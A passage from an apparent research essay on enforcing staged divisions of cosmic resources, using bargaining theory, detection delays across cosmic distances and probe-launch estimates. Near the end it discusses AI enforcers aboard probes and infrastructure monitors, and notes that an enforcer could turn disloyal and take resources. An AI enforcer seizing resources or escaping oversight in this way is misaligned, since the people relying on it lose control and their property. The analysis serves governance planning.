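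Political scientists call such methods salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who claimed to have cut his rivals' parties away like slices of sausage. Each step has to be small enough to avoid major retaliation.

The final division in Fearon's model depends on how much strength each piece of territory adds. Suppose an extra 1% of the territory adds two percentage points to a state's chance of winning. The first state starts with half and takes everything in about 26 periods. If it had started with less than 40%, it would have had to concede territory until it had almost none left. Fearon calls this offence dominance.

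If an extra 1% of territory adds only half a percentage point to the first state's chance of winning a war, its share rises gradually from 50% towards 70% and stops there. It would approach 70% from almost any starting point. The stable share is above half because the first state makes all the offers and war is damaging to the second. Other bargaining procedures can lead to a different stable division, but Fearon shows that it remains fairly close to equal when defence has a strong enough advantage.

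A division of space could therefore survive a few unequal releases if extra resources added little to a party's strength. If they added a lot, a slight imbalance after the first tranche might grow until one party had everything.

### Why large jumps in power are dangerous

War does break out in Fearon's model if a small piece of territory brings a sudden jump in strength, as a mountain pass might. The state that holds the pass would give it up if its rival could credibly promise to demand nothing more. The rival can't, so the holder may prefer to fight while it still has the pass.

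Fearon finds that any jump in a rival's chance of winning can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that this depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which matters little to a very patient state. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war. If war would destroy a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, only a jump from certain defeat to certain victory would be enough.

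The same threshold applies if one state is gaining power for some other reason, such as faster economic growth. Powell's general rule is that states fight when the shift in power within one period exceeds what they would jointly save by avoiding war.

The risk of a preemptive attack is a good argument for small tranches. If one release would raise a party's chance of conquering its rival by 30 percentage points, and war would destroy a fifth of what they own, the rival does better to attack before the release. Ten releases that each add three points give the rival no such reason at any single stage. But the total shift is still 30 points, and the rival may lose much of its share through a series of peaceful concessions.

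In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that the probability of conflict does not always fall as the losses from conflict grow, so the prospect of a destructive war may not always protect the parties. In an extension of their model, expanding one's territory today may raise the risk of conflict later.

Power can also shift between releases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. If so, a party with a modest lead in technology could gain more power while waiting for a tranche than from the tranche itself.

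### Tribute and small threats

A custodian facing a party strong enough to seize the remainder is like a weak country paying a stronger one not to invade. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) show in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* that steady payments work better than a single large one, because the stronger country would lose the remaining payments if it attacked.

Paying in tranches can work even when the payments make the aggressor stronger, as long as both sides value each extra unit as much as the last. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, war would initially bring the aggressor one unit a period. Each payment increases what it could gain by fighting, so the payments have to rise, but they level off at about 1.62 units.

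Conditional tranches could therefore restrain even a party that was able to take the remainder by force. But they would then be tribute, and the party's strength would determine how much it received, regardless of the share it was promised. The payments can also fail to prevent war if a poor party suffers more from each loss than a rich one gains, because the weaker side may then prefer an early war to a long series of rising demands.

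Small steps can also help the aggressor make credible threats. If war would hurt both sides and the aggressor can choose only between all-out war and peace, its threat of war isn't credible, so it gets nothing. Schwarz and Sonin show that if it can instead take visible actions that each carry a small risk of war, it may be able to extract nearly everything its victim stands to lose.

They illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Éon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He threatened to publish them unless the king gave him money and let him stay in England. Publication would have ruined d'Éon too, and the king refused. D'Éon then published a few fragments in a pamphlet, and France agreed to his demands. A party to a division could similarly send a few probes towards the remainder and hint that more would follow.

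These findings complicate Schelling's case for dividing a threat into small parts. Withholding a little of each tranche makes the custodian's penalties more believable, but the party it wants to restrain can also act in small steps. The advantage goes to whichever side can take smaller steps and lose less by each one.

### Breakers who can provide for themselves

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that the threat of being unable to borrow again is too weak to support lending to poor countries by itself. A country that defaults keeps the money it owed, and if it can save that money abroad or use it to buy insurance, it can do without further loans. Many economists used to think this threat was why poor countries repaid foreign debts.

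These figures illustrate a simple version of the argument, given by Cole and Kehoe (1997) in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*. Every second year, a government can start a project that costs £100 million and returns £150 million a year later. If it borrows at 10% interest and repays, it has £40 million left each time. If it instead defaults once and keeps all £150 million, it can deposit £91 million, which grows to £100 million in time for the next project, and spend the other £59 million. It can then fund every later project the same way without borrowing again.

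The first tranche could have the same effect as the unpaid loan. A party with a few stars and self-copying machines could build its own industry and keep growing without the custodian's help. Making the first release small might not prevent this. In Bulow and Rogoff's proof, the country's savings can start quite small and still replace everything it would have gained from future loans.

But the comparison is incomplete, because a tranche, unlike a loan, is a gift. Bulow and Rogoff's lenders charge the market rate, so a country with its own savings loses little when it can no longer borrow from them. A party that owns ten galaxies and is due to receive ten more loses the second ten if it is excluded. It can disregard that loss only if ten galaxies are enough for it, or if it can take the other ten without permission.

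Cole and Kehoe agree that the fear of losing future loans cannot support lending by itself. But they show that a default can also damage a country's other relationships, for example by deterring a foreign oil company that was negotiating to drill there. If those relationships bring lasting benefits, the country may repay even though nobody can impose sanctions on it. A self-sufficient party might similarly keep the agreement for the sake of trade.

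Where no such relationship exists, Bulow and Rogoff conclude that how much a country can borrow depends on the direct harm its creditors can do, for instance by disrupting its trade. For a division, this means once a party no longer needs the remainder, the custodian can safely release only as much as it could punish that party for misusing.

The four theories differ on small steps because they address different questions. Powell's model explains when small steps prevent war, and Fearon's shows what the weaker side may lose even without a war. Schwarz and Sonin argue that future payments give an aggressor a reason to wait. By Bulow and Rogoff's argument, that reason disappears if the aggressor can get the same benefits elsewhere. Whether small steps protect a division therefore depends largely on how much a party that breaks the agreement could take for itself.

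### How much a breaker could take

The earlier two-party model assumed that a party that broke the agreement could seize only the other party's half of the current tranche. Under that assumption, if the parties are patient enough that discounting is negligible, they can release up to half of the remaining resources at each stage.

Suppose a breaker also captures a fraction φ of whatever is left after the release. Count the remainder before the release as 1, and write *a* for the release rate. The breaker gains a/2 from the other party and φ(1 − a) from the remainder. It forfeits its own half of everything still to come, which is (1 − a)/2. The deterrence condition is therefore

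(1 − a)/2 ≥ a/2 + φ(1 − a), which gives a ≤ (1 − 2φ)/(2 − 2φ).

| Share of the remainder a breaker captures (φ) | Highest workable release rate (a) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% or more | none |

At 50%, the breaker takes its full entitlement by force, so exclusion costs it nothing.

The fraction φ can also be an average over good and bad outcomes. If a breaker has an even chance of winning the whole remainder in a war that would destroy a fifth of it, φ is 40%, and the highest release rate is only 17%. Two evenly matched parties might be in roughly this position from the start if nobody guards the remainder.

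The table uses the same φ at every stage. But if each tranche makes the parties stronger, φ rises, and they have to slow the releases as they go. With a fixed release rate of 10%, the agreement fails once a breaker can capture more than about 44% of the remainder.

A breaker might instead leave the remainder alone and seize everything the other party has already received. With equal shares, it would gain half of the stock released so far and forfeit half of the rest. Deterrence therefore ends once the custodian has released more than half of the total. If each release is 10% of the remainder, deterrence ends at the seventh release, which raises the total released from 47% to 52%. With the equal tenths in the *AI 2040* supplement, it ends at the sixth.

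A slower schedule only postpones the failure. At a release rate of 1%, the total passes one half at the 69th release. Since the parties can foresee the failure, the agreement may break down even earlier.

Protecting earlier shares helps more. If a party that broke the agreement could capture only a quarter of what the other had received, deterrence at a 10% release rate would last until the custodian had released 80% of the stock, which happens at the sixteenth release. The parties could make deterrence last longer by fortifying each tranche or using it up before the next one arrives.

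### How little it takes to reach other galaxies

A party might need only a tiny part of the first tranche to claim much of the rest. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch probes to every reachable galaxy. They count more than a hundred million reachable galaxies if the probes travel at half the speed of light, and about four billion at 99% of it. Each probe would build copies of itself on arrival and settle the rest of its galaxy.

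To collect so much energy, Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining of material for the next ones. They calculate that the mining would take about 31 years, with almost all the material extracted in the last four.

The estimate leaves out the energy needed to refine the material and build the factories. It also assumes self-copying machines that nobody has built and that would have to work after millions of years in flight. But the margin for error is large. By the same arithmetic, a party with one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output could launch all the probes in about seven years. If the project actually took a thousand times more energy, a party with a tenth of the output could still complete it in about seven years.

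Reducing the first tranche from 10% of the cosmic endowment to a few nearby stars would therefore still leave its owner able to take the rest. The plan to allocate only the first 1,000 light-years has the same weakness, since that region contains millions of stars.

An early launch does not guarantee a claim, because faster probes can overtake slower ones. If a breaker sent probes to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, at 99% of the speed of light, another party could launch more than 20,000 years later at 99.9% and still arrive first. The faster probes would need about three and a half times as much launch energy per kilogram and would have to brake from a higher speed. But a breaker that expected pursuit would send its probes as fast as it could, and then nobody could catch them.

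### Attack and defence in space

Launching probes to the remainder is worthwhile only if the breaker can keep what it claims. That depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war over it, which is unknown because no such war has been fought.

Distance favours defenders because an attacker has to bring its whole force across interstellar space, while the defender can draw on the energy and material of at least one star. The attacker also has to slow down to capture anything, which makes its ships easier to hit. While they are travelling at 99% of light speed, a one-gram pellet in their path would strike with the energy of about 130 kilotons of TNT. A defender about to lose could also destroy its own resources, leaving the attacker little to take.

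But attackers can fire pellets too, and a planet is an easier target than a ship because anyone can predict where it will be. An attacker can choose when to strike and concentrate its whole force on one system. The defender also gets little warning. An attack launched from 1,000 light-years away at 99% of light speed arrives only ten years after the light from its launch.

These advantages help more with destroying a rival than with capturing its resources. In the model, a breaker gains only from what it captures, so fast projectiles alone wouldn't make a breach profitable. They could still help a breaker remove the only other claimant to the remainder.

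Attackers probably have a greater advantage within the solar system than between galaxies, because the distances are short and a party can block a rival's sunlight by building collectors closer to the Sun. An early industrial lead could also matter. If industry doubles every year, a party that starts five years before its rival has 32 times as much industry for as long as both keep growing. The first releases may therefore be the most dangerous, because everyone's industry would still be close together.

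An advantage for defenders would help protect tranches that the parties had already settled, but not an empty galaxy. Whoever arrived there first would become its defender, and the custodian would have to attack to recover the resources it had been withholding. A defensive advantage could therefore make breaches more attractive if nobody was guarding the remainder.

The parties could send guards before anyone receives a tranche. If six hours of sunlight can launch settlers to every reachable galaxy, a similar amount should be enough to launch guards. With defence easier than attack, a small garrison might hold a galaxy against newcomers, so a party that broke the agreement could capture very little of the remainder. The parties would have to trust the guards from the beginning, since the same defensive advantage would make disloyal guards hard to remove.

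### Keeping the parties evenly matched

The parties could also reduce the danger by receiving tranches of equal value at the same time, which would shrink any existing imbalance in their shares. If one owns 60 units and the other 40, and each receives another 50, the stronger party's share falls from 60% to 55%.

The parties' shares of each tranche would also have to be equal in military value. Like the mountain pass in Fearon's model, a few stars close to a rival's main launch sites could be worth more in a war than a distant galaxy. The parties could keep such places empty or put them under joint control. They could also let one side divide each tranche in two and the other choose a part, which would give the divider a reason to make the parts equally useful.

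Staging also keeps a head start from lasting, if each party can build only on what it has received. Suppose two parties have equal tranches, and each party's industry doubles every year until it fills its tranche. A party that starts a year early is twice as strong as its rival until it runs out of room, and a year later its rival has caught up. Without the limit, it would stay twice as strong for as long as both kept growing. The gaps between releases would need to be long enough for the slower party to catch up, though very long gaps weaken deterrence.

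If equal tranches would still upset the balance of power, the parties can bargain over the shift in power itself. A party that is better at turning resources into weapons could dismantle some of its launchers before each release. This would solve Powell's commitment problem, because its rival would not have to rely on a promise of future restraint. But the party might not agree to this if rebuilding the launchers would be slow and it feared an attack in the meantime.

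A balance of power between the parties does not protect the custodian from them. If every release makes both parties stronger while the custodian's forces stay the same, they could eventually overpower the custodian together or race each other for the remainder. The custodian could use some of the remainder to strengthen its forces, but it would then have less to release and more power to abuse.

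### Limiting launches

Another approach is to control the means of reaching the remainder. Forethought suggests limiting the number of objects sent into orbit and requiring several countries to approve before anyone claims or uses resources in space. It also proposes new laws that would either require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or allow only missions that others have verified to be scientific. Because few people expect such travel soon, Forethought thinks this restriction might pass without much resistance.

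A limit on energy use could slow a mass launch and still leave the parties very rich. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, a party restricted to one millionth of the Sun's output would need almost 700 years to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and it would have about 20 million times as much energy as humanity uses today. But it could still send probes to more than a million galaxies within ten years, so the parties would also need to restrict the launchers.

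These restrictions would have to begin early. Forethought mentions the option of delaying rules until the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year while the Earth's barely grew, it would overtake the Earth's in less than seven years. That would leave little time to set up inspections, and the leading party would have a growing reason to obstruct them.

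Restrictions on launching would also stop working once the parties could launch from their own tranches. Protecting the remainder would then depend more on guards already stationed there.

### Defending one another

With more than two parties, a promise to defend any victim could make a breach much riskier. Suppose there are ten equally strong parties, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the combined strength of those fighting. A party that breaks the agreement by attacking one other has a 50% chance of winning. If the other eight join the defence, its chance falls to 10%.

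Parties that have promised to defend each other may not do so when one is attacked, because each would prefer to leave the fighting to the others. Their reasons to help are strongest when resources add greatly to military strength, since a successful attacker would then become more dangerous to them too. If resources add little, they have less reason to intervene, but the victim is also more likely to be able to defend itself. The parties could make the promise more reliable by placing some of their forces in each other's territory, so that an attack on one would also be an attack on the rest.

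A defence pact is also vulnerable to a coalition of its own members. Two of three equal parties could attack the third and split its holdings, raising each attacker's share from a third to a half. The custodian could threaten to exclude both from later tranches, but it would then face two parties with all the resources released so far. A larger group has some protection, because a member that joins an attack may be the next victim. If four of five equal parties remove the fifth, three of them can turn on the fourth, and none of the four knows in advance which one it will be.

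## Can a breach be detected in time across cosmic distances?

A promise to defend a victim and a threat to withhold the attacker's next tranche are both useless until somebody learns of the attack. In the family example, the brother finds his desk empty the same day. But news between stars travels no faster than light, so a party could keep collecting tranches for thousands or millions of years after breaking the agreement.

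### How long the news takes

News of a breach can't travel faster than light, which takes a little over four years to reach Earth from the nearest star, about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and 2.5 million years to reach Earth from Andromeda. If the custodian works from Earth and the locked resources are near the breach, its order has to travel the same distance back, so a penalty for a theft in Andromeda would take effect about five million years after the theft at the earliest.

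No government has dealt with such delays. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did when sent by ship between England and Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star would take about 17 times as long.

In Forethought's example of a trade between galaxies, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in Andromeda. Earl agrees to spend resources on "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl on his computers. Andy cheats, and Earl finds out two million years later. Earl can then stop making hedonium, but Andy has already had two million years of it. The news may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners, who could keep trading with him until then.

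Earl might never detect a breach, because computers running copies of him probably look much the same from a distance as computers running hedonium. Territorial expansion is easier to observe, but a careful party could hide that too. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) describes how an alien civilisation could do this. In each galaxy it reaches, it postpones any activity visible from afar until the light can no longer escape the region it will eventually settle. Outsiders then notice nothing until it arrives. Ord thinks a patient civilisation might lose little by the delay. A party to a division could use the same method to settle the remainder.

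Even a party that hid nothing would give little warning of a breach. Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to an observer when it first becomes visible.

### Adding a delay to the model

In the two-party model, everyone discovers a breach immediately. Suppose instead that L further stages pass before anyone does. The victim doesn't notice the loss because its shares are so far away. Until the discovery, the breaker therefore seizes the victim's half of every tranche, while the custodian keeps sending the breaker the other half. Suppose also that both parties are patient enough for discounting to be negligible.

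Count the remainder before the breach as 1. Each release leaves a fraction 1 − a of it. There are L + 1 releases before the penalty starts, so (1 − a)^(L+1) is left at that point. The breaker has gained half of everything released since the breach and forfeits half of what is left. The deterrence condition is

(1 − a)^(L+1) / 2 ≥ (1 − (1 − a)^(L+1)) / 2.

This holds when (1 − a)^(L+1) is at least one half, which gives

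a ≤ 1 − 2^(−1/(L+1)).

If there is no delay in discovering a breach, the custodian can release up to 50% of the remainder at each stage, as before. The limit falls to 29% if discovery takes one further stage and to 6.7% if it takes nine. A party that steals only once has less to gain, so the limits for deterring a single theft are higher, at 38% for a one-stage delay and 16.5% for a nine-stage delay.

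The custodian must not release more than half of the remainder before it could discover a breach. Making the releases smaller and more frequent doesn't help, because more of them then take place before the discovery.

Impatience makes the limits stricter. With a discount factor δ, the condition becomes (δ(1 − a))^(L+1) ≥ 1/2. The time between the breach and the first withheld tranche must therefore be shorter than the time it takes a reward to lose half its value. The table applies this to releases a century apart, assuming the custodian acts as soon as the light arrives.

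| Distance the news must travel | Delay | Most the custodian can release per century, with no discounting | Yearly discount rate above which no release rate works |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the nearest star | 4 years | 50% | 0.7% |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| From Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 0.003% | 0.00003% |

Withholding could therefore deter breaches among neighbouring stars, where news of a breach arrives well before the next release. Across a galaxy, it could deter only parties that value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. At the distance of Andromeda, it would fail even if the agreement had only a one-in-a-million chance each year of collapsing for other reasons.

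The relevant delay is the time it takes news of a breach to reach whoever controls the breaker's next tranche, and that controller need not be on Earth. If a custodian in Andromeda watched the parties there and also guarded the resources they were due to receive next, the delay could be close to zero. But the parties would then need a custodian they trusted in every region, and these custodians would be too far away for anyone at home to supervise.

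### False alarms

Some reported breaches will not have happened. Observers might mistake a natural change in a galaxy's light for construction, or a rival might forge a report. If the penalty is permanent exclusion, an honest party with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each stage has an even chance of being excluded within 69 stages.

Like false accusations, false alarms weaken the deterrent. When discovery takes nine further stages, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each stage lowers the highest workable release rate from 6.7% to 1.8%. If the chance is 6.7% or more, no release rate works.

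Large parties would have many more chances of being accused. Suppose a party has a million settlements, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm at each stage. The chance of at least one alarm is then 63% at every stage, so a rule that excluded the whole party after one report would probably remove it almost immediately. The same arithmetic applies to real breaches by a few settlers whom their government could not control.

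A temporary exclusion does less harm than a permanent one when imposed by mistake, but it has to last longer if thefts are discovered slowly. If the custodian releases 5% of the remainder at each stage and discovers a theft at once, excluding the thief from the next two tranches is enough to deter it. If discovery takes nine further stages and the thief goes on stealing until then, the exclusion has to last for 22 tranches. An innocent party would lose about 10% of its remaining share if excluded from two tranches and 68% if excluded from 22. Slower discovery therefore requires a harsher penalty, based on older evidence that is harder to check.

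Checking the evidence takes time too. Judges on Earth who sent a question to Andromeda would wait five million years for the answer. They could keep the accused party's tranches locked until then, but at any ordinary discount rate, the tranches would lose nearly all their value to an innocent party. Several independent observers near each settlement could resolve most cases much faster, because they could compare their records before reporting.

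### What waiting costs

Slow releases would give observers more time, but the universe's expansion gradually carries resources out of reach. Ord estimates that a ship or signal leaving now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. About three of these pass out of reach every year, or roughly one part in five billion of the total volume.

Over a thousand years, the loss is about 3,000 galaxies, or one part in five million. Ord puts it at about 0.02% over a million years and about 20%, or four billion galaxies, over a billion years. Over ten billion years, the length of the extended *AI 2040* schedule, the loss would be about 80%.

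These percentages stay about the same for ships travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, although slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies. At 10% of light speed, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter as they could near light speed. The figures also assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that some rival models that have not been ruled out would remove the limit on how many galaxies are reachable.

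The physical loss from waiting is tiny compared with the effect of impatience. After a million years, 99.98% of the galaxies would still be reachable, but the promise of a share would be worth almost nothing to a party that discounts the future at 0.1% a year. For a party that cared equally about all times and trusted the agreement to last, waiting a million years would be worthwhile if it improved the outcome by more than one part in 5,000.

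Delay also wastes the light of stars not yet enclosed by collectors. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. If future technology can extract energy from matter more efficiently, perhaps by dropping it into black holes, the lost starlight would hardly matter.

The loss of reachable galaxies also limits what the custodian can control. Guards who left early could hold distant galaxies for later release, but Earth would still have to tell them who had kept the agreement. After a billion years, an order sent from Earth could no longer reach about a fifth of the galaxies. The guards there would have to follow a rule fixed in advance or judge the parties themselves.

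### When regions lose contact

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculates how many messages can pass between our galaxy and a distant colony if each side replies only after hearing from the other. Light leaving today can reach only galaxies now within about 16.6 billion light-years. The colonists' journey and each later message use up part of that distance. The total is about 2,770 one-way messages for a colony in NGC 300, a galaxy about six million light-years away, but only about 70 for one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away.

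If every release in Perseus–Pisces required a report to Earth and an order in return, there could be at most about 35 conditional releases, however patient the parties were. Everyone could also work out which release would be the last, so the problem of the final tranche would arise again.

If settlers spread at nearly the speed of light, seven-eighths of the volume they eventually occupy will be too far away for anyone there to send even one message home. If they spread at about 26% of the speed of light, half of it will be. A custodian on Earth could never learn of a breach in those regions, so a threat to respond by withholding a later tranche would be empty.

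Neighbouring regions would remain in contact for much longer. Ord expects that nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before cosmic expansion separates them in about 150 billion years. After that, no group could punish a breach in another, but none could invade another either.

The dangerous period is shortly before the separation. An aggressor could send a fleet to a neighbouring group while the journey was still just possible, knowing that news of the conquest could never reach a custodian in its own group. Guards at the destination could still resist the fleet, but the threat of withholding would have no effect.

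Galaxies that gravity holds together never separate in this way. The Milky Way, Andromeda and the other members of our Local Group, about 55 galaxies, will stay within reach of each other, so they will always need some protection against a breach. A custodian could keep withholding resources there, but only until they ran out.

### An AI enforcer on every probe

Forethought proposes to deal with these delays by putting an AI enforcer aboard every probe that leaves the solar system. The enforcer would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would watch the growth of local industry, prevent the colony from building an AI that could overpower it, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts between star systems. An enforcer in Andromeda could check whether Andy was running the copies of Earl and compel him to do so, without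 first contacting Earth.

Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. The code could be badly chosen, and identical enforcers could share the same bugs. The surveillance would also have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility in each star system, which some people would consider incompatible with privacy or self-determination. Enforcers in remote regions would eventually stop receiving updates to their rules. The essay suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the regions had lost contact with each other, which would limit how long anyone had to live under them.

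The enforcers would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain at least 10²¹ stars. With one enforcer at each star, each enforcer's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in 10²¹. Forethought sets this standard partly because a single colony might be able to destroy everything around it, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light. Protecting property would require much less reliability, because if one enforcer in a thousand failed, the others could still contain most of the thefts.

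Forethought would probably oppose the proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the enforcers would apply only a narrow code.

Withholding could be a useful backup for imperfect enforcers, though it would add nothing if they worked perfectly, because no breach could succeed. Suppose an enforcer stops 90% of attempted thefts and reports those at once, while the rest continue for nine more stages before anyone notices. In the two-party model with negligible discounting, the highest workable release rate is then about 89%, compared with 6.7% without the enforcer. A small remainder would be enough because a party that attempted a theft would probably fail and lose its later tranches. But an enforcer that became disloyal could take the local remainder as well.

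The parties might accept something weaker than an armed enforcer. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers how to police a limit on the resources any one civilisation may own. A single strong enforcer would have to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly but keep them concentrated enough to win. A norm that neighbours enforced together would probably fail somewhere, since among billions of civilisations a few would ignore the limit and pool their resources. A third option, which the post credits to Jacob Watts, is to build monitors into every civilisation's infrastructure. These would delete irrelevant information and alert others to dangerous activity, but would have little power themselves.

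Withholding would be more useful alongside such monitors than alongside armed enforcers, because monitors cannot punish a breach. The monitors would make a breach much harder to hide and would probably reduce false alarms. But their reports could not travel faster than light, so the parties would still need a custodian nearby.

### Before the probes leave

Most of these difficulties disappear while everyone still lives in the solar system. Light from the Sun reaches Earth in eight minutes and Neptune in about four hours. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site within months or years, and a custodian could correct a wrong verdict before the next release. The parties could also take their time, since by waiting a thousand years they would lose only one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies.

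A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Forethought's essay suggests using this period for a trial. Each person would get ten times their present resources, then ten times as much again if the results were acceptable, instead of immediately receiving a ten-billionth of everything within reach. About seven more steps would give them their share of a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The commenter wants to discover what goes wrong before distances become large, and doesn't propose penalties for misconduct.

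If the parties added such penalties, steps of this size would be a strong deterrent. A party that seized everything an equal neighbour owned would double its holdings but forfeit the next step, which would have multiplied them by ten. It would gain an amount equal to its current holdings and lose nine times as much, so it would have a reason to stay honest as long as it valued the next step at more than a ninth of its face value. Even after the last step within the solar system, a party that cheated could still lose the right to claim other galaxies.

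However, each step would also make unauthorized probe launches easier, so the parties would need joint control of all launchers well before the final steps. Forethought warns that colonists who left without an enforcer might outrun or overpower one sent after them. Discovering an illegal launch a few hours later could therefore be too late, even though the custodian could still withhold the owner's next tranche. Inspectors would have to find the launcher while it was still under construction.
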